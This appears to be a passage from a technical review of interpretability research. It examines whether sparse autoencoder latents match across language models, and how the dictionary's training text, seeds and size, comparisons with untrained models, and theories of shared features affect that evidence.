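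This is compatible with the SVCCA of 0.84 for the same base and instruct models, because the two tests measure different things. Suppose fine-tuning adds the same vector $c$ to every activation and changes nothing else. Every feature keeps its direction and strength, so a new dictionary could learn the same latents and put $c$ into its offset. SVCCA between the old and new decoder directions would then be 1. But the old dictionary has no offset for $c$, so its latents would fire at the wrong strengths. If the squared length of $c$ were ten times the variance of the activations and the old dictionary could not reconstruct $c$ at all, its explained variance would be about −9.

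A rotation of the activation space would have a similar effect. The failure of the old dictionary therefore shows that the activations changed, and the SVCCA result suggests that many features remained. Nobody has shown that the change in Gemma was a shift or a rotation. The tests also used different layers (6 for the transfer, 12 for SVCCA), and Lan and colleagues filtered out half of the matches before calculating their score. Fitting a stitch between the base and instruct models and then applying the old dictionary would show how much of the failure a linear change can explain.

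The average cosine similarity between the activations of the base and fine-tuned models was 0.96 for Mistral and 0.67 for Gemma, which gave some advance indication of these results. Calculating it takes much less compute than training a new dictionary. But with only two models, we can't say how reliable it is or what cutoff to use.

### The dictionary's own training text

Even for the same model, the latents a dictionary learns depend on the text used to train the dictionary. A dictionary trained without legal documents is unlikely to learn a latent for case citations, even if the model has such a feature.

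Lan and colleagues compared EleutherAI's dictionary for Pythia-70m, trained on the Pile, with one they trained on RedPajama, another large text collection. Only 4.6% of matches remained after filtering. SVCCA showed some similarity at layers 1, 3 and 5 but almost none at layers 2 and 4. They suggest that the difference in training text may explain the low similarity.

Their other experiments make this doubtful. Two of their own dictionaries that differed only in the random seed kept 2–4% of matches, so changing the text did not reduce the share below what retraining alone would produce. Apart from the different text, EleutherAI's dictionary also had about 80 times as much training data as theirs, passages eight times as long and half as many active latents. They compared RedPajama with OpenWebText at equal training length and again found a mixture of similar and dissimilar layers, but at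 100 million tokens, dictionaries that differ only in seed are hardly more similar.

Training length can greatly affect similarity even when all the text comes from a single source, as Ghosh and colleagues found with FineWeb. In GPT-2 small, only about 70% of latents matched between 100 and 400 million tokens of training, although the loss barely changed. Poor matches can also be misleading. In one of their examples, the encoder and decoder matchings both paired the same two latents, but the less-trained latent responded to the word "average" and the other to mathematical formatting.

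The clearest evidence that training text affects similarity comes from a set of GPT-2 small dictionaries with 12,288 latents each. The table shows the share of latents that had a close match after one change to the training. The first three rows are for dictionaries trained on OpenWebText.

| Difference between the dictionaries | Latents with a close match |
|---|---|
| Random seed | 55% |
| TopK or BatchTopK | 54% |
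| 16 or 64 active latents | 43% |
| The Pile or RedPajama | 29% |
| OpenWebText or RedPajama | 24% |
| OpenWebText or TinyStories | 15% |
| The Pile or TinyStories | 11% |
| RedPajama or TinyStories | 6% |

Switching between TopK and BatchTopK lowered the share of matching latents no more than changing the seed did. Switching between two broad text collections roughly halved it, and switching to children's stories lowered it much further. The model was the same throughout, so these differences come entirely from the dictionaries. The dictionaries still reconstructed activations from the other collections reasonably well, so they seem to divide much the same space into different latents.

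The training text also affects how well dictionaries for the same model agree across seeds. *FaithfulSAE* tests whether dictionaries are less stable when their training text is unlike anything the model has learned. For Pythia-2.8B, dictionaries trained from two seeds shared 29% of their latents when the text was the model's own output, 22% with either of two instruction collections, and 13% with a third, FLAN. For Pythia-1.4B, they shared 71% with each of the first three datasets and 61% with FLAN.

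These results only partly fit the idea. Self-generated text did worse than the Pile in all five models in the earlier comparison, although it should be the most familiar text to them. The researchers suggest that web collections are already diverse enough to cover what the models have learned. The generated text may also be too narrow. Pythia-2.8B's texts, for example, began with only 3% of the tokens in its vocabulary. Each share comes from a single pair of seeds, so differences of two or three percentage points may be noise.

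The share of latents that dictionaries had in common also depended on which model generated the training text. Dictionaries for Pythia-2.8B shared 29% of their latents when trained on that model's own output and 23% when trained on Pythia-1.4B's. For Pythia-1.4B, the share was 71% with its own output and 69% with Pythia-2.8B's. Training each dictionary on its own model's output would therefore mix differences between the texts with differences between the models. Training both on the same text avoids this, even if that text suits one model slightly better.

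Selecting different activations from the same text can also change a dictionary. Ghosh and colleagues compared random selection with a method that picks activations far apart from one another. With 5 million tokens for Gemma-2-2B, the second method selected activation vectors that were on average 29% longer. Dictionaries trained with this method generally reconstructed activations less well, but descriptions of their latents scored better in 79% of comparisons across all models and settings. Two research groups could therefore use the same text and still train their dictionaries on quite different data.

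### An experiment to separate size from data

A suitable experiment would train one family of models in every combination of several sizes, text collections and random seeds. Three of each would make 27 models. The collections could be English web text, computer code and text in another language, with the same number of tokens in each. All models would share a tokenizer trained on a mixture of the three collections, so that differences in how text is split do not affect the correlations.

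Reseeded models are needed at every size because the ceiling may change with size. Let $S_{aa}$ be the average score between two models of size $a$ that differ only in their seeds, $S_{bb}$ the same for size $b$, and $S_{ab}$ the average score between models of different sizes. All three use the same text collection. The effect of size is then

$$\Delta_{\text{size}} = \tfrac12\,(S_{aa} + S_{bb}) - S_{ab}.$$

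Suppose that the average similarity is 0.80 between two small models, 0.70 between two large ones, and 0.72 between a small model and a large one. The effect of size is then the mean of the first two values minus the third, or 0.75 − 0.72 = 0.03. If only the small models had been retrained with different seeds, the effect would appear to be 0.80 − 0.72 = 0.08. The same formula gives the effect of pretraining text if $a$ and $b$ stand for two text collections and the model size is fixed. Measuring the effect of size separately for each collection and comparing the results would also show whether size and pretraining text interact.

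The experiment should use the same dictionary recipe for every model but set the width in two ways, first with the same number of latents for every model and then with the same number per dimension. A trend that appears with only one of these probably comes from the dictionaries. Researchers should also train each dictionary until its agreement across seeds levels off, and match every latent against the same number of candidates at the same relative depth.

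To separate the effect of the model's training text from that of the dictionary's, the researchers would train all the main dictionaries on an equal mixture of the three collections. For a few models, they would also train dictionaries on a single collection. They could then compare the difference between a code-trained and a web-trained dictionary for the same model with the difference between a code-trained and a web-trained model that have the same kind of dictionary.

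Gemma Scope 2 includes JumpReLU dictionaries with 16,384 latents for every layer of the 1B, 12B and 27B Gemma 3 models, which *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* uses. These dictionaries would extend the comparison to a size ratio of 27, but Gemma 3 has only one training run per model size, so it has no reseeded models. Pythia offers several sizes, a regular and a deduped version of its training text, and reseeded versions of at least the 70M and 160M models. That is enough for a first measurement of the effect of size among small models. Testing a strong contrast in pretraining text would require new models.

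## Whether matches come from the models, the text or the dictionary method

If a latent for Arabic script in one model fires on the same tokens as a latent in another, both models may have learned to represent Arabic. The match could also come from the text, since Arabic letters are distinct tokens and might produce distinctive activations in any network that processes them, trained or not. Or it could come from the dictionary method, since both latents were found with sparse autoencoders, which may learn similar latents regardless of what the models represent.

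These explanations predict different results when researchers change one part of a comparison and keep the rest:

| Source of the match | One model is untrained | The dictionaries learn from different text | The dictionaries are of different types |
|---|---|---|---|
| The models converged | Matches disappear | Matches remain for features common in both texts | Matches remain |
| Any network passes on regularities of the text | Matches remain | Matches disappear where the texts differ | Matches remain |
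| The method imposes similar solutions | Matches remain | Matches remain | Matches disappear |

Models learn from text, so shared text may also be why they converge. The text explanation in the table covers only regularities in the text that would appear in the dictionary even if the model had learned nothing.

Dictionaries retrained on the same model from a new seed often differ, so the dictionary method cannot force a single solution. It could still make certain kinds of latents more likely, and joint training on several models directly rewards agreement between them.

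### Interpretable latents in untrained models

If text alone can produce interpretable latents, dictionaries for untrained models should contain them. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared TopK dictionaries for each trained model with dictionaries for three untrained versions of it: one with random weights that had the same mean and variance as the originals, one with random weights but the trained embeddings, and one from before the first training step. As a negative control, they kept the trained weights but gave every token a new random vector each time it occurred.

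A language model then described what each of 100 latents per dictionary responds to, and used each description to judge whether the latent fires on given tokens. In Pythia-6.9b, the descriptions worked about as well for the untrained versions as for the trained one, while the control was close to chance. In smaller models such as Pythia-70m, the descriptions worked less well for the untrained versions.

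Latents in the trained and untrained models differed in how widely their firing was spread across tokens. The entropy $-\sum_v q_v \ln q_v$ measures this spread, where $q_v$ is the share of a latent's firing that falls on token $v$. It is 0 for a latent that fires on a single token and about 2.1 for one that fires equally on eight. Entropy rose with depth in the trained models, but in the untrained ones it was generally lower and did not rise, so their latents mostly responded to one or a few tokens.

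Heap and colleagues suggest two possible causes. Language is already sparse, since most words are absent from most sentences, and random layers may preserve this sparsity. Random layers may also strengthen or even create it. They built toy models to show that both causes are plausible but left the question open.

A latent for the token "Paris" requires little more than a consistent vector for that token. Two untrained models with the same tokenizer meet that condition, so their "Paris" latents could correlate at close to 1. The best-matched latents between Pythia and Mamba were mostly for individual tokens, so their matches are the easiest to explain by the text. A match between latents for a theme that many different words can express is better evidence that the models learned something in common, even if the correlation is lower.

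### A trained model against a randomised copy

Lan and colleagues applied their geometric comparison to a trained Pythia-70m and a copy with random weights. They trained dictionaries for both models on 100 million tokens of RedPajama, each with 32,768 latents, 32 of them active per token. The dictionaries for the randomised copy captured 63–80% of the variance, nearly as much as the 70–82% for the trained model, so poor reconstruction cannot explain a low match.

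SVCCA and RSA scores were both very low, even between corresponding layers, and only about 1% of the matches remained after filtering. Lan and colleagues conclude that their method detects the model's computational structure and not just the sparsity of the text.

The 1% is weaker evidence than it seems, because briefly trained dictionaries are so unreliable that few matches would survive even between identical models. Lan and colleagues' own briefly trained dictionaries kept only 2–4% of matches when no randomised model was involved. In a dictionary of 32,768 latents, that is roughly 660 to 1,310 pairs, compared with 330 for the randomised copy.

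The geometric scores are more informative. Two dictionaries for the trained model with different seeds had an average SVCCA of 0.376 between corresponding layers. The randomised copy scored well below this, even though it kept the trained embeddings, which should have made its latents easier to match. Filtering and SVCCA are therefore unlikely to produce a high score for just any two networks that read the same text. This favours the explanation that the similar geometry of matched latents comes from the models.

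The SVCCA comparison does not show why latents fire on the same text. Random layers could rearrange the directions of single-token latents without changing which tokens they fire on, and SVCCA would then be low even though the latents matched well. Also, in Heap and colleagues' experiments, untrained models looked least like trained ones at the Pythia-70m size. A more direct control would match latents between two untrained models with different seeds by activation correlation, and report the results separately for single-token latents and the rest. This would show how high a cross-model score can get without any learning.

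### What the method contributes

The dictionaries that Korznikov and colleagues kept close to random starting directions also did well on measures other than reconstruction. They scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained dictionaries. On a test of editing specific facts, they scored 0.73 and the fully trained dictionaries scored 0.72. The direction of an interpretable latent may therefore depend more on its random starting point than on the model.

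This weakens interpretability as evidence of shared features, but it does not explain cross-model matches. There is no obvious reason why dictionaries with independent random directions would match. One could test this by comparing two such restricted dictionaries, one for each model. Their matching score would be a stricter baseline than the one Wang and colleagues took from fully random dictionaries.

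The dictionary method has a clearer effect on which features can be matched. In one of Korznikov and colleagues' artificial datasets, all 3,200 features were equally common, and a TopK dictionary recovered 99.9% of them. In another, some features occurred in one of every 16 examples and others in about one of every 300,000, and all four types of dictionary recovered almost exclusively the most common features. Dictionaries for two models will therefore tend to contain the same common features and omit the same rare ones, so we can infer little from the share of matching latents about whether the models have rare features in common.

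The type of dictionary mattered too. When the features were equally common, a BatchTopK dictionary recovered only 3 of the 3,200, although it explained about 67% of the variance. If dictionary methods imposed the same solutions everywhere, two such similar ones should not differ so much.

### The atomic-feature theory

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, propose a reason why separate dictionaries should agree. They postulate that a model represents a text $x$ as

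$$f(x) = A\,z(x).$$

The $M$ columns of $A$ are the directions of the atomic features. The vector $z(x)$ lists how strongly each feature is present, and at most $K$ features are active at once. This setup resembles the account of superposition in *Toy Models of Superposition*, but it requires the representation to be exact and the directions to be far enough apart that $z(x)$ can always be recovered from $f(x)$.

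Under these assumptions, the atomic dictionary is the only efficient one if the texts are varied enough to include every combination of $K$ features. Any dictionary that reconstructs all the vectors exactly then needs at least $K$ active latents. If it has exactly $M$ latents, with $K$ active, it must be the atomic dictionary, possibly in a different order, as in the theorem that Song and colleagues use. If it has fewer than $M$ latents, at least $2K$ must be active on some text.

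Peng and colleagues explain this with an analogy to vocabulary. Someone who always sees a tree next to a pavement could use one word for the pair instead of two. But to describe a tree on its own, they would need the word for the pair plus a word for the absence of a pavement. Separate words for "tree" and "pavement" allow shorter descriptions across a wider range of scenes.

Real dictionaries probably have far fewer latents than the model has features, and they learn from a particular collection of text. The theory's recovery principle covers this case. Number the features from most to least common, and let $p_i$ be the share of texts in which feature $i$ is active. A well-trained dictionary with $m$ latents recovers every feature for which

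$$p_i \ge C\,T(m), \qquad T(m) = \sum_{j>m} p_j .$$

Here $C$ is a constant and $T(m)$ is the combined frequency of all features beyond the $m$ most common. As $m$ grows, $T(m)$ shrinks and the dictionary recovers more features, starting with the most common. The result assumes that the dictionary allows the right number of active latents and that no feature always occurs with another. A separate theorem extends the result to broad features that are active whenever a narrower one is.

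The guarantee is weak in practice. If frequencies fall as $1/i^2$, $T(m)$ is roughly proportional to $1/m$, so with $C = 1$ the theorem covers only the $\sqrt m$ most common features, or 64 for a dictionary of 4,096 latents and 362 for one of 131,072. Dictionaries recovered many more features in the researchers' simulations. The theory therefore predicts that some latents will recur, but not what share.

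### Testing persistence across sizes and texts

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into one vector for purposes such as search. They trained TopK dictionaries of nine sizes on embeddings of 90 million texts. They called a latent persistent if one-to-one matching paired it with a latent in every larger dictionary, with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 each time.

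| Latents | Persistent, Gemini | Persistent, Nemotron | Matched after a change of seed, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59.2% | 50.6% | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 72.6% | 69.4% | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 48.5% | 38.9% | 54.5% |

The researchers emphasise that about 70% of the latents in a 4,096-latent dictionary persist through five larger dictionaries. Matching by activation correlation gave 60% for Gemini and 66% for Nemotron. At 32,768 latents, only about half of Gemini's persist, but retraining at the same size with a new seed loses almost as many. Most of this loss therefore comes from unstable dictionary training rather than the change in size.

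More common latents were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts. When exactly one of two latents persisted, it was the more common one 80–92% of the time in dictionaries of 16,384 to 65,536 latents. Lim and colleagues found that frequency was a much weaker predictor of whether a latent recurs under a new seed, at 61%, but they studied smaller dictionaries for Pythia-70M.

Persistence is evidence that many latents are not accidents of dictionary size. But because the model, the text and the method all stayed the same, we can't tell from it which of them the latents come from. In a second test, the researchers varied the text by training dictionaries of 16,384 latents on the full collection, on datasets built from Wikipedia, on the remaining datasets, and on two random groups of datasets. Between 26% and 59% of decoder directions matched across these dictionaries.

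The baseline was principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the embeddings vary most. At most 15% of its directions matched, and usually about 1%. This is evidence against the idea that any fixed method applied to one model will produce matches. But PCA is an easy baseline to beat, because small changes in the data can rotate components that explain similar amounts of variance. Some of the collections also overlap, since the full one includes the others.

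When the dictionary's training text changes but the model stays the same, a substantial share of latents remains, which suggests that these latents come from the model rather than the text. The lower end of the range is close to the 24–29% that earlier work found for GPT-2 small dictionaries trained on different web collections, so much of a dictionary still depends on its text.

A third test compared broad and narrow features across dictionary sizes. In Gemini's dictionary of 512 latents, a single latent fired on at least 88% of the test words beginning with each of "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". With 2,048 latents, the broadest fired on all the "ah" words but only 24–39% of the words in the other three groups, which had their own latents. With 131,072, a broad latent again fired on at least 93% of each group, alongside the narrower ones. Feature splitting may therefore reverse as dictionaries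 grow. The drop in the broad latent's coverage disappeared when the researchers allowed more active latents in the smaller dictionaries, so it may mostly result from too strict a sparsity limit.

On this account, many neighbourhoods of similar latents also result from a restricted dictionary. In Claude's dictionary, the latents for places in San Francisco would each mix a common feature for the region with a more specific one. In Gemini, the median cosine between latents for words beginning with "a" was 0.14 with a dictionary of 32,768 latents and 0.01 with one of 131,072. If this holds for language models, part of the shared geometry that Lan and colleagues measured could come from both dictionaries mixing related features in the same way. The method would then help create the geometry, but both models would still need to have the related features.

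### Matching the two embedding models

Peng and colleagues also matched latents between Gemini and Nemotron. The two models' embeddings have different numbers of dimensions (3,072 and 4,096), so the researchers compared how strongly latents fired on 89 million shared texts instead of comparing decoder directions. Between the two dictionaries of 131,072 latents each, they found about 11,000 one-to-one pairs with a correlation of at least 0.7 (8% of each dictionary) and 27,000 with at least 0.5 (21%). These are lower bounds, because the search considered only a limited number of candidates for each latent.

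Some pairs have clear subjects, such as trade tariffs (0.65) and trigonometric half-angle identities (0.58). Others overlap only in part. In a pair for telescopes (0.60), the Nemotron latent also fires on microscopes and other lenses, but the Gemini latent does not.

Larger dictionaries had more matched pairs, but the pairs generally made up a smaller share of each dictionary. This is compatible with the recovery principle, which guarantees a growing number of features but not a constant share, and with the falling agreement between seeds. The researchers go further and suggest that $z(x)$ may be the same for all models, with only the directions in $A$ differing. Matches for 8% of latents show that the two models share thousands of features, but they are weak evidence that all models share a single list of features.

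Both models also produce embeddings for whole texts, and the dictionaries' training data came from datasets used to fine-tune Nemotron. The researchers suggest testing the residual streams of language models next.

### Sparse codes and the dense vectors behind them

If models share features but store them in different directions, comparing which latents fire should reveal more similarity than comparing the original, dense vectors. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, give a reason. Write each representation as a sum of directions $a_i$ with strengths $z_i$, plus noise. The similarity of two items is then

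$$\langle f(x), f(y)\rangle = \sum_i z_i(x)z_i(y) + \sum_{i\ne j} z_i(x)z_j(y)\langle a_i,a_j\rangle + \text{noise}.$$

The first sum depends on the features that the items share. The second sum depends on how a particular model happens to arrange its directions. Comparing only the firing strengths removes the second sum.

The researchers used photographs and their captions to get 30 sets of representations from language, text-embedding, image and multimodal models. In random samples of 1,000 items, they found each item's ten nearest neighbours in two models and counted how many were the same. The overlap was usually higher for sparse codes than for dense vectors, especially between image and text models.

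An image model never receives text tokens, so token identity cannot explain its agreement with a text model. When the two were trained separately, their agreement supports the view that models converge on similar features of what the images and captions describe. The evidence is much weaker for two language models. Their dense vectors already had very similar neighbours, so sparse codes agreed only slightly more than dense vectors when ten neighbours were compared, and they agreed less when 100 were compared.

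Part of the gain may also come from how the vectors were processed before the comparison. Sparse autoencoders subtract a learned offset, which started at the average vector here, and the researchers dropped latents that fired on more than 10% of items. The dense vectors in the comparison were raw. In a separate experiment, subtracting the average from the dense vectors increased agreement for every pair of models. A fairer comparison would do this before testing whether sparse codes increase agreement further.

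Bangachev and colleagues also matched individual latents one to one and found that the overall correlation between matched latents was thousands of standard deviations above that for shuffled items. This rules out chance, but in a large dataset even a weak correspondence can produce a result that many standard deviations above the shuffled baseline.

In their experiment with single words, language and text-embedding models agreed more closely on common words than on rare ones. Agreement fell roughly linearly with $1/\sqrt f$, where $f$ is a word's frequency, so a word a quarter as common has about twice the shortfall in agreement. The pattern held for words that were a single token in every model and within single parts of speech. There is no reason to expect an untrained network to represent common words more consistently, so this result suggests that the text affects agreement through what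 the models learn from it.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the broadest version of the model explanation, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, in 2024. It holds that as models grow and learn from more data, their representations approach a common representation of the world, whether they learn from text, images or other data. The main evidence was that stronger language models matched vision models more closely on which of 1,024 image-caption pairs from Wikipedia were nearest neighbours.

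Huh and colleagues suggested that models might converge on how often things occur together, measured by $\log \frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)P(y)}$ for items $x$ and $y$. If so, models would converge because their data share these statistics. Bangachev and colleagues object that the statistics may differ between datasets, and that vectors with a few thousand dimensions may be too small to store them for billions of items. They propose instead that models converge on which features each item has.

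In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue that the evidence for convergence between images and text is much weaker than later work assumes. Among only 1,024 items, an item's nearest neighbours may not resemble it closely, so two models can agree simply because the set contains no closer match. With millions of items, a vision model's nearest neighbour for a car might be another car photographed from the same angle, while a language model's might be a caption about the same make of car.

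The researchers kept the original 1,024 items as queries but searched for neighbours in larger collections. When the collection grew to 15 million items, the overlap between the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLlama fell from 13.5% to 0.8% for the ten nearest neighbours, and from 5.8% to 0.1% for the single nearest. The lower figures are still thousands of times higher than chance, but they show very little agreement on fine detail.

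Agreement remained stable when the neighbourhood grew in proportion to the collection, at 1% of all items. The original test used ten neighbours among 1,024 items, which is also about 1%, so it measured agreement on broad categories. The rise in agreement with language-model strength also levelled off for recent models. Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and text models share coarse structure but have not converged on one representation.

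This also affects how to interpret Gröger and colleagues' finding that agreement on nearest neighbours remains after correcting for chance, including for video and language models. They proposed an "Aristotelian" version of the hypothesis, in which models converge only on local neighbourhoods. Koepke and colleagues reply that ten neighbours in a sample of about 1,000 are not very local, so the remaining agreement may also be coarse. The same concern applies to Bangachev and colleagues' comparison of sparse and dense representations, which used samples of 1,000.

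Koepke and colleagues' criticism concerns convergence between models trained on different kinds of data. Models trained on the same kind of data still agreed as the collection grew, so these results are not evidence against shared features in language models. But even fine-scale agreement on neighbours would not prove that individual latents match, since two dictionaries can divide the same space differently.
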